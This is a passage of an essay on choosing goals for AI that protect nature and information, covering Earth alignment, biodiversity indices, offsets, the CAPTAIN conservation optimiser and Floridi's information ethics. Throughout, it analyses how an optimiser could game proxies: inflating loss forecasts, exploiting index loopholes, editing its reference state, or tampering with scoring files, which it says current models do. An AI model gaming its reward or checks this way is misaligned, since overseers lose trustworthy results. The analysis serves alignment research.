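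In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) make the more political proposal that people should develop and use AI to promote "planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". The eleven authors, from universities, scientific institutions and Microsoft, address governments, companies and investors, and say little about what goal an AI itself should have.

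They give three criteria. AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power should not be concentrated. AI should also support social cohesion, trust and reliable information, because societies without these struggle to make long-term decisions. A system can meet the criteria to varying degrees.

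Earth alignment requires more than Korecki's minimal rule. Gaffney and colleagues contrast it with "do no harm" because they want AI to actively help reduce emissions and restore nature. They also consider effects beyond AI's own electricity use, such as the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes a product cheaper, so people buy more of it and total consumption rises. Self-driving cars, for example, might use less fuel per mile but still increase traffic by making empty trips and encouraging people to live further from work.

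They write that the state of the biosphere has value under their principle, but the principle's stated purpose is human benefit. It gives strong reasons to protect the Amazon, which affects the climate of a continent, and much weaker ones to protect a cave with its own species of blind shrimp. In the last man's world, it would give no reason to protect either. Its advantage is that governments can adopt it without agreeing whether a river has value in itself.

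*AI aligned with the planet*, a guide from the Exponential Roadmap Initiative, which Gaffney co-founded, already simplifies the principle to aligning AI with a goal of halving emissions every decade. The original article doesn't give that figure. This goal is easier to check than social cohesion, but it omits two of the three criteria, and a long economic depression might satisfy it.

### What would the AI measure?

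Planetary boundaries look well suited to a cautious AI because they are limits. Earth scientists have proposed nine, covering processes such as climate change, freshwater use and ozone depletion. The annual *Planetary Health Check* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK, 2026) reports that humanity has breached seven of them. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that all seven are getting worse and that four, including the one for biosphere integrity, are in the high-risk zone.

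The planetary boundaries define safety by the conditions of the Holocene, roughly the last 11,700 years, when people developed farming and cities. The biosphere also worked during the ice ages before it. The boundaries therefore describe a planet that suits people, so they fit Earth alignment better than they fit Rolston's view.

One of the two measures scientists use to judge the integrity of the biosphere is the number of extinctions per million species-years (for example, a million species observed for one year). The Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025*, a summary of the previous year's assessment, gives the current rate as over 100 and the boundary as 10. If there are 8.7 million species of complex life, the boundary is equivalent to 87 extinctions a year and the current rate to more than 870. Biologists have not named most of these species, so nobody can count the losses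 directly.

The other number is the share of the world's potential plant growth that people harvest or prevent. The same summary puts it at 30%, against a boundary of 10% and a high-risk threshold of 20%. A website by Globaia, which makes visualisations of Earth science, gives 21%. Depending on which figure it used, an AI would conclude that the world was far past the high-risk threshold or only just past it.

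Maps of these measures are also coarse. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025) used a global vegetation model to simulate two measures, human use of plant growth and ecological disruption, for every year since 1600. It found critical losses on more than half of the world's land. Each square on its map is half a degree across, or about 55 km at the equator, so an AI could destroy a small ancient wood without noticeably changing the square's value.

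WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) mentions other indicators, all of which show decline: the Red List Index, which tracks changes in species' risk of extinction; the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares a region's biodiversity with pre-industrial conditions; and WWF's own Living Planet Index, which tracks vertebrate populations. As long as nobody is optimising for any of these indicators, their agreement makes each more credible. But a capable AI with one of them as its goal could improve the number without improving the health of nature.

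| Measure | A cheap way to score well |
|---|---|
| Extinction rate | Keep a few members of each species in zoos, tanks and seed banks |
| Human use of plant growth | Irrigate deserts and leave the new plants unharvested |
| Intactness compared with pre-industrial times | Remove farms and towns |
| Average change in monitored populations | Breed the smallest populations and ignore unmonitored ones |

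Combining the measures would block some of these shortcuts. An AI that had to improve intactness as well as the extinction rate couldn't rely on zoos. But all four measures could improve if people disappeared, so adding more ecological indicators doesn't make people any safer.

### How an index can rise while half the animals vanish

The Living Planet Index, an average of changes in wildlife populations, fell by 73% between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that this figure doesn't measure how many individuals, populations or species have disappeared. Newspapers often misreport it as the loss of 73% of the world's wildlife. WWF says that about half of the populations it tracks are stable or growing.

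Our World in Data (2026) explains that the index covers almost 36,000 populations and combines them using a geometric mean and some weighting. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. With this method, a halving and a doubling cancel out, which seems fair when populations differ greatly in size.

Suppose one population halves, from 1,000,000 to 500,000, and another grows from 100 to 400. The ratios are 0.5 and 4, their product is 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The index therefore rises by about 41%, even though the total number of animals falls by nearly half, from 1,000,100 to 500,400.

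Conversely, if the large population grows to 1,500,000 and the small one falls to 10, the index drops by 61% while the number of animals rises by half.

An ecocentrist might say that the index is right in both cases. In the first, a species that was close to extinction is safer, and the common one still has half a million members. But the index doesn't count the grazing, seed spreading and food for predators lost with the other 500,000. An AI rewarded for the index would learn that 300 births in a small population more than make up for 500,000 deaths in a large one. It could let the common species fall to 250,000 before the index fell back to its starting value.

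A small share of populations can also dominate a real index. Brian Leung and colleagues found in 2020 that fewer than 3% of the populations in the global vertebrate data, all in extreme decline, were responsible for the average fall. Without them, the average trend was upward. Those collapses were real and deserved attention, but an AI pursuing a better score could concentrate on a few hundred populations and neglect the rest, or find reasons to stop monitoring the worst ones.

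### When people are paid for the number

Governments have already turned ecological measures into targets through biodiversity offsets. A developer who destroys habitat in one place pays to create, restore or protect habitat in another, with the aim of "no net loss". A 2019 review by Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that about a third of the policies and projects with reported results had achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands. Most of the studies measured only area. None of the four studies of forests found a success, although about two thirds of the world's offsets are in forests.

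Some offsets earn credit for preventing habitat loss, so the credit depends on a guess about how much would have been lost without them. Martine Maron and colleagues found in 2015 that Australian offset policies assumed habitat losses of up to 4.2% a year. On average, the assumed rates were more than five times recent rates of vegetation loss.

Suppose a mine destroys 100 hectares of woodland and its owner protects another 200. If unprotected woodland disappears at 4.2% a year, protecting the 200 hectares saves about 115 of them over 20 years, more than the mine destroyed. If the true rate is 0.8%, it saves only about 30, and the region ends up with about 70 fewer hectares than it would have had without the mine and the offset. The owner therefore benefits from forecasting a high rate of loss. An AI rewarded for averted losses would have the same incentive, and might be much better at making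 the forecast persuasive.

England has tried to make such calculations more exact. Since February 2024, most new developments there have had to leave at least 10% more "biodiversity units" than existed before. An ecologist scores each habitat for distinctiveness, from 0 to 8, and for condition, from 1 to 3. The units are roughly the area in hectares multiplied by both scores, with adjustments for location and, for newly created habitat, for delay and the risk of failure.

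A 10-hectare field with a distinctiveness of 4 and a condition of 1 is worth 40 units, so the developer has to deliver 44. A richer habitat in good condition might score 6 for distinctiveness and 3 for condition, which gives 18 units per hectare. If the adjustments halve this to 9, about 4.9 hectares are enough. The developer can then build on the other half of the field and report a 10% gain without anyone having to count the animals living there.

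This resembles what happened when six English councils adopted similar rules early. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the developments in their sample would reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34%. In the calculations, this loss was offset by promises of smaller but better habitats, often years later. Developers were to manage most of this habitat on or next to their sites. The researchers doubted that councils could enforce the promises. In 2024, Natalie Duffus and colleagues found that the metric was a poor guide to invertebrate diversity.

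The lawmakers did foresee that a landowner could clear a site before the survey to lower its starting score. The law therefore tells assessors to use the earlier condition if someone deliberately degraded the land after 30 January 2020. Fixes like this work fairly well against builders, who know only a few tricks and face inspectors who know them too. But a capable AI could search through every combination of habitats, dates and locations that the rules allow.

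### How the objective changed CAPTAIN's choices

Researchers have also compared objectives directly, using an AI system that chooses land to protect. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced this system, CAPTAIN, which learns in a simulated landscape, a grid of cells with many species whose numbers change as the climate warms and people disturb more land. At each step CAPTAIN surveys the landscape and spends part of a fixed budget on protecting an area, which keeps disturbance there low. The researchers reward it according to the outcome, and over many runs it learns by trial and error which choices earn more reward.

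They trained versions of CAPTAIN with different rewards and compared each with random choices, averaging over 250 simulations.

| Reward | Average result compared with random choices |
|---|---|
| Species that survive | Saved 26% more species |
| Commercial value of the surviving species | Cut species losses by only 10.9% |
| Area protected | Protected 27.6% more cells but lost 13.6% more species |

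The version rewarded for area bought the cheapest cells. In these simulations, land generally costs more where people disturb it more, so the cheapest cells were probably the ones that least needed protection. The effect on species varied a lot between runs, and overall losses did not differ significantly from those under random choices. Maximising area apparently did not help species, and may have harmed them. Governments have long set international conservation targets as a percentage of land and sea, and Silvestro and colleagues warn that such targets encourage governments to protect places that nobody wanted to use.

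The version rewarded for species chose cells whose species complemented one another, so that fewer were left out, rather than simply picking the cells with the most species. CAPTAIN's advantage over random choices fell from 26% to 20% when it could survey only once, at the start. With repeated but error-prone surveys of the kind that volunteers carry out, the advantage was still 24.9%.

CAPTAIN also did well on real data about 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, where the task was to protect at least 10% of every species' range within a limited budget. It succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with at most 2% for Marxan, the most widely used conservation planning software. The choice of objective matters more as optimisers improve, because less of the result is left to chance.

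*Ranked Prioritization of Groups in Combinatorial Bandit Allocation* (2022) found the same problem when it compared algorithms for directing conservation effort, using data from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. One algorithm, LIZARD, maximised the total reward but served the highest-priority groups worse than random choices did. A second algorithm balanced the total reward against those priorities and did best on the combined objective. The more weight the researchers gave to the priorities, the lower the total reward it could reach.

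Later work on CAPTAIN shows that systems with almost the same score can choose quite different areas to protect. In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on data about 583 marine species around New Zealand. Their model predicts that 60 species end up Critically Endangered without protection, and the trained systems cut this to 5 or 6. Two of the systems left exactly 5 species in that category and none in the next, Endangered, yet their choices of area differed by 48%. Anyone who thinks that a particular reef has value in itself would care which of the two the government used. The researchers trained each system only once, so small differences between them mean little.

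Training CAPTAIN only on the worst quarter of simulated futures, to make it more cautious, did not clearly help, and it left two species Endangered where the comparable system left none. The simulated disturbances were so mild that each trained system got the same result in all ten test runs. They never caused an ecological collapse, so CAPTAIN could not learn from them how to guard against one.

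Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, turned from protecting land to restoring it. They trained five versions of CAPTAIN with the same reward for keeping costs down. The rest of the reward ranged from carbon alone to biodiversity alone. Each version then restored about 30% of the land in 100 simulations with 500 species.

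When only carbon was rewarded, the restored landscape gained 24% more carbon and extinction risk fell for 30% of species. When only biodiversity was rewarded, the landscape gained just over 11% more carbon and the risk fell for about three quarters of species. Rewarding both did almost as much for species as rewarding biodiversity alone, even when carbon had four times the weight. A small weight on a neglected good can therefore prevent most of the damage, at least when protecting it requires little sacrifice of other goals. However, part of the improvement follows from the scoring, because the simulation lowers a species' risk when that species occupies enough restored land, which is close to what the biodiversity reward rewarded.

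The pattern was similar when they applied three of the versions to about 3,800 species of trees and shrubs in South America's Atlantic Forest. The carbon version captured about 70 tonnes of carbon per hectare and left 42 to 55 species with no restored habitat. The version with equal weights captured 54 to 59 tonnes and left 3 to 16 species without any. The biodiversity version captured 30 to 37 tonnes and left 2 to 8 without any.

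Even the reward for biodiversity involves choices that ecology can't settle. The researchers mention a list of more than 570 biodiversity metrics. In the metric they built, a Critically Endangered species counts 64 times as much as a species of Least Concern, the safest category. Choosing 64 is a judgment about how much extra weight rare species deserve, and another team could reasonably have chosen 10 or 1,000.

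CAPTAIN's reward formula also contains a loophole. For each species, the reward depends on the share of its population that lives in restored cells. A species with 100 members in restored cells and 900 elsewhere scores 0.1. If the 900 die, it scores 1. CAPTAIN can only choose which cells to restore, so it can't kill them to raise the score, but an AI that also managed the land outside those cells could.

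## Could an AI protect information itself?

An AI that followed Leopold would protect a valley's soil, water and wildlife, but it would have no reason to spare a statue carved into the valley's cliffs. In 2001 the Taliban blew up two such statues, the giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, Luciano Floridi argues that the statues deserved some respect for their own sake, even though they weren't alive and couldn't feel anything.

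The philosopher Floridi first developed information ethics as a foundation for computer ethics. In *Information ethics* (1999), he observes that people who break into computers often don't think they have done anything wrong, because they see no victim and treat the break-in as a game. He therefore wanted a theory that starts from whatever an action affects, even a database, and asks what is good for it.

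### Everything as information

A chess pawn is an example of what Floridi calls an information object. It has a colour and a position, and rules determine how it moves and captures. If someone loses the wooden piece, the players can put a cork on its square and carry on, because the game doesn't depend on the wood. Floridi thinks we can describe anything this way, as a bundle of properties and the ways it behaves and responds.

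Such a description is one "level of abstraction", a choice of which features to consider. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi imagines three people discussing a car. A collector mentions its anti-theft device, a mechanic says that the engine isn't the original, and an economist complains about the price of spare parts. All three may be right. The informational level leaves out nearly every feature that distinguishes one kind of thing from another, so it applies to people, trees, statues and files.

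The infosphere consists of all information objects, with their processes and relations. It includes our ancestors, future generations and things that are merely possible. It excludes only things that contradict themselves, such as a round square.

Floridi's main argument that all these objects have worth uses the example of Mary, a woman born brain-dead. Kant based human dignity on reason and freedom, which Mary will never have, yet most people think that nobody may simply take her organs. Her being alive could explain why she deserves respect, but not why her corpse would still seem to deserve some, as Hector's did when Achilles dragged it behind his chariot. Floridi concludes that the minimum condition for having worth must be one that even a corpse meets, and proposes that this condition is being an information object.

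This worth is "minimal" and "overridable", so almost any serious consideration can outweigh it. It also comes in degrees. Floridi gives the highest dignity to responsible agents, because only they can understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it. He includes human beings, "full-AI robots", angels and God among these agents.

### The four laws

Floridi numbers his laws from zero:

- Law 0: do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
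- Law 1: prevent entropy.
- Law 2: remove entropy.
- Law 3: promote the welfare of information by increasing its quantity, quality and variety.

Breaking a lower-numbered law is worse, so burning down a library is worse than failing to write a book. In his later chapter, Floridi rewrites law 3 to call for the flourishing of information objects and of the infosphere as a whole. The new version omits "quantity," the word most likely to mislead a machine that can make copies.

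Few actions satisfy all four laws. Even restoring a painting destroys some old varnish. For Floridi, most good actions are good because they leave the infosphere better off on balance. But he also holds that some acts, such as torturing an innocent child, are wrong whatever good follows. An AI trying to improve the infosphere would therefore need to know which acts are always wrong, and the four laws don't list them.

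### What Floridi means by entropy

In physics, an object's entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements of its parts are compatible with its overall state. When an ice cube melts in a glass of water, its molecules can be arranged in many more ways, so entropy rises. The total entropy of an isolated system never falls.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, used "entropy" to mean the average uncertainty about what a source will send next. If the possible symbols have probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Entropy in this sense does not depend on whether a message means anything or whether its loss would matter to anyone.

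Floridi uses "entropy" in yet another sense, to mean the destruction or impoverishment of information objects. Burning a manuscript and painting a portrait both increase physical entropy, but only the burning would normally count as entropy in his sense.

Floridi's account of Shannon is less reliable. In 1999 he wrote that a message with more information has less randomness and therefore less entropy. In Shannon's theory, a less predictable source has more entropy, and its messages carry more information on average. The mistake doesn't damage Floridi's ethics, because he is interested in meaning, which Shannon set aside. But an engineer who took the laws literally could easily program an AI to target the wrong quantity.

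Floridi also gives a tentative list of 27 properties that make the infosphere flourish, and for many of them he names the corresponding form of entropy. Some of the properties conflict. Disclosure is the entropy of confidentiality, and secrecy is the entropy of dissemination, so publishing a private diary removes the second kind of entropy but causes the first. Completeness also conflicts with currency, which can require deleting old criminal records. The list gives no weights, so an AI could not use it to decide whether to publish the diary.

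### Entropy structures

Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders tried to make the theory exact, at least for computers and networks. The definitions come from their 1999 paper, *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*.

Floridi and Sanders begin with a set *X* of all the states a system can be in. They write *x* ≤ *y* when *y* has at least as much entropy as *x* and so is at least as bad. The relation ≤ must be a pre-order, which means it is reflexive (*x* ≤ *x* for every state) and transitive (if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z*). Two states are equivalent, written *x* ~ *y*, if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *x*. They call the triple (*X*, ≤, ~) an *entropy structure*.

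A pre-order may leave some pairs of states uncompared. The simplest way to avoid this is to give every state *x* a number λ(*x*), called its level, and say that *x* ≤ *y* whenever λ(*x*) ≤ λ(*y*).

An action *A* takes the system from a state *x* to a state *x*′, written *x A x*′. The same action may have different results from different starting states. In *Entropy-changing actions*, Floridi and Sanders sort actions as follows.

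| Label | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Whenever *x A x*′, *x*′ ≤ *x* | The action always ends in a state with the same or less entropy |
| Evil | For some *x* and *x*′, *x A x*′ and *x* ≤ *x*′ | The action can end in a state with the same or more entropy |
| Benign | Whenever *x A x*′, *x* ~ *x*′ | The action always ends in an equivalent state |

The definitions of good and evil are deliberately asymmetrical. An action is evil if even one instance of it is bad, but it is good only if every instance is good.

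Unfortunately, the order is reflexive, so an action that leaves *x*′ the same as *x* satisfies *x* ≤ *x*′ and counts as evil, as well as good and benign. Running an antivirus program on a healthy computer would be evil by this definition.

The 2001 journal article, *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, mostly fixes this in its wording. Floridi and Sanders call an action evil there if it can lead to a state that is "greater in the entropy ordering". If "greater" means strictly greater, doing nothing is no longer evil. But the article gives no new formal definition and refers readers to the 1999 text for one. It also uses "benign" for an action that lowers entropy, where the earlier text meant one that leaves entropy unchanged. The formal definition is easily fixed by requiring that an evil action be able to reach a state *x*′ such that *x* ≤ *x*′ and not *x*′ ≤ *x*.

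The new wording also has a gap when the order doesn't rank some states against each other. An action now counts as good if it never leads to a greater state. Suppose an AI melts down a bronze statue to cast a bell, and the order doesn't rank statues against bells. The bell isn't greater than the statue, so melting the statue counts as good.

### A virus, bit by bit

In *Virus*, one of the worked examples of their method, Floridi and Sanders describe a computer by a pair (*c*, *s*), where *c* is its actual program state and *s* is the state it ought to be in. The level λ(*c*, *s*) is the number of bits in which *c* and *s* differ.

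A computer with eight bits, for example, might have the correct state 10110010. While it works properly, *c* and *s* are identical and λ is 0. A virus changes *c* to 10010111. Three bits are now wrong, so λ rises to 3 and the virus's action is evil. A program that restores the three bits brings λ back to 0. The method also detects a virus that is set to activate on a certain date and hasn't yet done anything, because its code already departs from the correct state.

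The restoring program counts as good only if it never makes any computer worse. If it deletes one healthy file in a million runs, it counts as evil. This standard is far too strict for an AI whose every useful action carries some risk, but a designer could replace it with a limit on the probability of harm.

Counting bits is also a poor way to rank harms. Floridi and Sanders admit that one wrong bit in certain parts of a computer could have unpredictable consequences. An AI that minimised the count would rather flip one bit that switches off a hospital ventilator than a thousand bits that slightly discolour a holiday photograph. It could also lower the count by editing the official description, *s*, to match the damage. Current models find this kind of exploit when they can access their own scoring files.

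### People still have to choose the order

The virus counts as evil only because someone specified a correct state without it. By the same mathematics, if a government specifies that every phone should contain its spyware, removing the spyware moves *c* away from *s* and counts as evil.

Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that an entropy structure "encapsulates human value judgement". In *Entropy-based Information Ethics*, they explain that physicists can define entropy absolutely, but a change to someone's files may be beneficial in one situation and harmful in another. They warn that their definition of evil could become circular without a prior view of what makes a structure good or bad. They also give the example of a text editor, whose designer may treat mistakes in ordinary words as worse than mistakes in mathematical symbols, or the other way round.

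The formalism therefore doesn't determine what goal an AI should have. A designer can turn any quantity *V* they want to maximise into an entropy structure by setting λ = −*V*. Good actions are then those that never reduce *V*, whether *V* is the total welfare of sentient beings or the number of paperclips. Choosing λ thus raises all the difficulties of specifying the earlier theories.

The structure can still help once people have made that choice. A network of ten components with 1,000 states each has 10³⁰ possible states, far too many to examine one by one. In their *Conclusion*, Floridi and Sanders suggest using ordinary judgement to set the order and then rigorous reasoning to work out how an action moves the system within that order. An engineer might prove, without listing every state, that a backup program never increases the number of corrupted records.

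But no method of this kind could settle every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Floridi and Sanders point out in their *Introduction* that someone could construct a moral question whose answer depends on whether a program stops. For example, a script might run an arbitrary program and erase an archive if that program ever stops. Nobody has a general procedure for deciding whether such a script will erase the archive. This limit applies to any theory that judges actions by their consequences. A cautious AI could respond by refusing to run scripts it can't analyse.

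### Blank files, random files and endless copies

Suppose a designer skips the difficult task of choosing an order and tells an AI to minimise Shannon entropy. The table compares three files of eight million bits. Shannon entropy is a property of the source that produces a file, so each figure describes a typical source of that kind. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English has roughly one bit of entropy per letter.

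| Contents of the file | Entropy of the source |
|---|---|
| Eight million zeros | 0 bits |
| A novel of one million letters, stored at eight bits per letter | About 1 million bits |
| The results of eight million coin tosses | 8 million bits |

An AI told to minimise the entropy of a disk that holds a novel wipes the novel and fills the disk with zeros. If the designer reverses the instruction, because higher entropy means more information in Shannon's theory, the AI overwrites the novel with random bits. The novel's entropy lies between these extremes, so pushing entropy as far as possible in either direction destroys the novel.

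An AI that minimised physical entropy would do worse. The Sun produces entropy more than ten trillion times as fast as all human bodies combined, so the AI would have a strong reason to put out the Sun if it could. Floridi rejects this reading, calling it an "impossible and ridiculous struggle against thermodynamics".

Counting information objects instead of bits avoids the problem of blank disks but rewards copying. An AI could fill every data centre with copies of the same one-line file. Floridi has a good answer, since he lists redundancy as a form of entropy and says it would be silly to call destroying an old copy of a database a crime. But he also asks readers to imagine two worlds that differ only in whether the only copy of a database survives, and he thinks the world where it survives is very slightly better.

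But if only distinct objects count, the AI can make each file different. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different strings of 80 bits, or almost 150 trillion per person. They meet the requirement for quantity and, if it is taken literally, the requirement for variety, so only the requirement for quality excludes them.

Floridi would surely say that these strings lack quality. His list of qualities includes accuracy, reliability and fertility, and he says that the infosphere improves as it becomes more meaningful. This is a reasonable answer, but the AI would then need a way to measure meaning. If its designers use human ratings, the AI is following a human-centred proxy. Otherwise, they have to explain why a poem is better than 80 random bits without referring to anyone who might read it.

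Preserving information can also cause problems. Floridi writes that there would be no evil in an infosphere where nothing ever changed. An AI that aimed only to avoid evil would therefore be satisfied with a frozen universe. *Good*, a 2017 conference abstract, similarly argues that banning entropy absolutely would end all change in nature and make science stagnant. The objection is fair if applied only to laws 0 to 2, but law 3 requires improvement, and Floridi insists that he is no conservationist. He compares the moral agent to a gardener, who transforms the land for the better.

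A more serious worry is that if a pawn survives when a cork replaces the wood, an AI might conclude that a rainforest survives when a detailed enough record replaces the trees. The record would be safer from fire and disease and take up much less space. Floridi answers that a person or a forest can be described as an information object without being only that. At other levels of abstraction, the tree is alive and the person has rights. For human beings, he says, we should turn to the analysis of human rights. This blocks the replacement of people, but it relies on human rights rather than the four laws. Protecting the trees relies on biocentrism or ecocentrism, with all the difficulties of those theories.

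### A gardener who knows everything

Floridi's most useful advice for a powerful AI is to be careful. He holds that our first duty is to understand before acting, and that moral education consists mainly of learning not to interfere, because we seldom know what even a well-meant action will lead to.

However, this caution depends on ignorance. Floridi does not object in principle to eugenics, human cloning or other radical ways of reshaping the world, only to carrying them out without understanding the consequences. A superintelligence might understand the consequences much better than we do, or be wrongly confident that it did. Either way, it would have little reason to hold back from rebuilding the world, which Law 3 would encourage.

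Floridi's ranking of dignity could also favour the AI over us. If responsible agents matter most because they can understand and improve the infosphere, a superintelligence that does both far better may seem to deserve more respect than any person. Floridi can reply that dignity depends on having the ability at all, so people and capable machines have equal standing. Even with equal standing, an AI that copies itself could outnumber people. People who lack the ability, such as newborn babies, would again have to rely on human rights for protection.

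### Himma, Brey and Capurro

Kenneth Himma, in *There's Something about Mary* (2004), argued that Floridi's arguments don't establish the intrinsic worth of every information object, and that the claim conflicts with ordinary intuitions. Few people think they owe anything to a speck of dust. Floridi's general reply to such objections is that the worth is tiny and easily overridden. He adds that moral sensitivity has widened before and that, since we make mistakes, it may be better to include too much than too little. For an AI, including too much isn't obviously the safer mistake. A person who respects dust slightly will still sweep the floor, but an optimiser adds up slight claims, and the total for all dust could be large.

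In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008), Philip Brey accepts that some lifeless things deserve respect but denies that this gives them intrinsic value. We respect a neighbour's wedding ring because it matters to the neighbour, and we may respect an ancient temple because it matters to humanity. Even if rocks and temples did have value in themselves, it wouldn't follow that everything does, because each might have it for a different reason. Both points seem right, and they seriously weaken Floridi's case. The first also applies to the corpse in his argument, since people may respect it for the sake of the person who died and the grieving family.

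Brey's best-known objection is that information ethics makes a human being as valuable as a vat of toxic waste. This is a little unfair, because Floridi ranks responsible agents, who can improve the infosphere, above everything else. Brey expects the reply that people have additional worth at other levels, and answers that information ethics then gives no guidance of its own. His other comparison, between Shakespeare and pulp fiction, is harder for Floridi to answer, because neither book can understand or improve anything. *Hamlet* might rank higher because of its effect on readers, but that is close to Brey's own view.

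Brey would repair Floridi's theory by holding that many lifeless things, though not all, deserve respect because of their actual or potential value to persons. An AI that followed this version would look after museums and let people dispose of toxic waste. It would also have no reason to spare a statue that no person would ever see or care about again, so the repair gives up Floridi's idea that things can matter apart from their value to people.

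In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* (2008), the philosopher of information Rafael Capurro argues that value arises from the ways people live together and use things, and is not a property of the things themselves. He also thinks the four laws are unworkable, because they would forbid deleting viruses and spam. In 2007, people sent nearly 97 billion emails a day, and more than 40 billion were spam. He points out that memory works by selection, so a mind or an archive that never discarded anything would be useless.

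Floridi had distinguished objects, which at worst have no value, from "messages", which affect other objects and can be bad. On this view, a virus deserves no respect because it does damage. Capurro finds the distinction unclear. An unwanted email, for example, is both an object stored on a disk and an attempt to affect whoever opens it. The formal version handles the virus much better. If the correct state of the computer contains no virus, deleting it lowers the level and is good. But someone had to decide that the computer is better off without the virus, which is roughly what Capurro means by saying that value comes from us.

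### Tegmark's physics challenge

Nobody appears to have proposed information ethics as the goal of a superintelligence. Floridi addresses it to people, especially those who design and build digital systems. The AI4People project, which he led, published a much more conventional ethical framework in 2018. Its five principles were beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, and the first four came from medical ethics.

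The nearest discussion in AI safety is probably *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge* (2014) by the physicist Max Tegmark. Physically, everything is an arrangement of particles, so giving an AI a final goal means saying which arrangements are better. Tegmark worries that goals in everyday language may stop making sense as the AI learns more. He imagines an AI programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging kindness and churchgoing, then discovers that there are no souls. Its goal no longer refers to anything, so nobody can predict what it will do.

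Goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, don't have this problem. But Tegmark sees no reason to think any of them would lead to a future with humans in it. The blank disk and the extinguished Sun illustrate his concern. Floridi's own idea of entropy has the opposite problem. A world with less destruction and more meaning sounds worth having, but "destruction" and "meaning" have no physical definition that would stay fixed as the AI's understanding changed.

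The meaning of "information object" may not stay fixed either. Brey observes that we can work out a tree's age from its rings only because we have concepts of trees, rings and time, which a Martian might lack. An AI with very different concepts could divide the world into different objects, and a statue might not be one of them. Floridi thinks reality has an informational structure independent of any mind, but that nobody can know it directly. An AI could not count the objects in a structure it could not observe, so its designers would have to tell it which of our concepts to keep.

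## Would an AI aligned with human values protect non-humans anyway?

All four theories leave people to decide what an AI should protect. Human-centred proposals start from what people want. If people already care about hens, forests and ancient statues, an AI that served people well might protect these things without a theory of why they matter.

### Russell, Yudkowsky and Gabriel

Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do. He worries about a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, because it doesn't know that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. A robot that was unsure of its owners' preferences would ask first, and would spare the cat only because the family loves it.

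Yudkowsky's CEV, from 2004, relies instead on what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI acts where those predicted wishes agree and holds back where they conflict.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compares six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, observed choices, informed preferences, interests or values. He distrusts observed choices because people want things that harm them, sometimes want to harm others, and learn to expect little when they have had little. Informed preferences don't solve this, since a well-informed person can still be cruel. Gabriel prefers moral principles, but because people disagree about morality, he thinks the task is to find principles they can all accept as fair, not to discover the true ones. He suggests looking for what moral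 traditions already share, such as human rights, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or combining their views by voting and similar methods.

The three proposals could treat hens differently. Russell's machine would observe that many shoppers buy the cheapest eggs. An AI following CEV would predict what those shoppers would want if they knew how the hens lived. Gabriel's proposal would require a rule about cages that egg farmers and vegans could both accept. He says principles, unlike preferences or interests, can include animal welfare and the intrinsic value of nature, but whether they do depends on the people who choose them.

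### Do human preferences already include animals?

Russell and Yudkowsky argue similarly that because people care about animals, an AI that serves people will protect animals as far as people want it to. If it went any further, they argue, it would be acting against people's wishes.

How much protection this gives depends partly on whether people's concern grows with the number of animals. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues reported a survey that asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, people who read that 2,000 birds were at risk offered $80, those who read 20,000 offered $78, and those who read 200,000 offered $88. An AI that acted on these answers as given would spend hardly more on 200,000 birds than on 2,000. A defender of CEV can reply that people would correct this mistake if they thought about it for longer.

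People also vote differently from how they shop. In 2018 about 63% of California voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, when fewer than one in five American laying hens lived outside cages. As with Baum's environmentalist who likes to speed, the values an AI learns depend on whether it watches what people buy or asks what they think is right.

Farms slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Few people want those chickens to suffer, but they do want cheap meat, and much of the suffering is a side effect of producing it. This is probably the best reason to expect a human-centred AI to help animals. If it could make cultivated meat, grown from cells, that tasted better and cost less than chicken, most people would have little reason to support chicken farming. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* adds that AI safety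 researchers already care about animals, and its author can't think of one from the field's early days who would refuse to take animal sentience seriously.

But human-centred proposals count everyone's preferences, and safety researchers are a tiny minority. A contribution to the online debate *AI alignment to humans will in practice avoid moral catastrophes to animals* rejects that claim, arguing that an AI that follows its users' intentions will help them keep mistreating animals, and that even a well-chosen method of combining people's moral preferences will favour humans over other species. Cheap meat substitutes may not be enough to protect animals either. Italy banned the sale of cultivated meat in 2023 and Florida did so in 2024, so some people evidently want to keep animal farming for its own sake.

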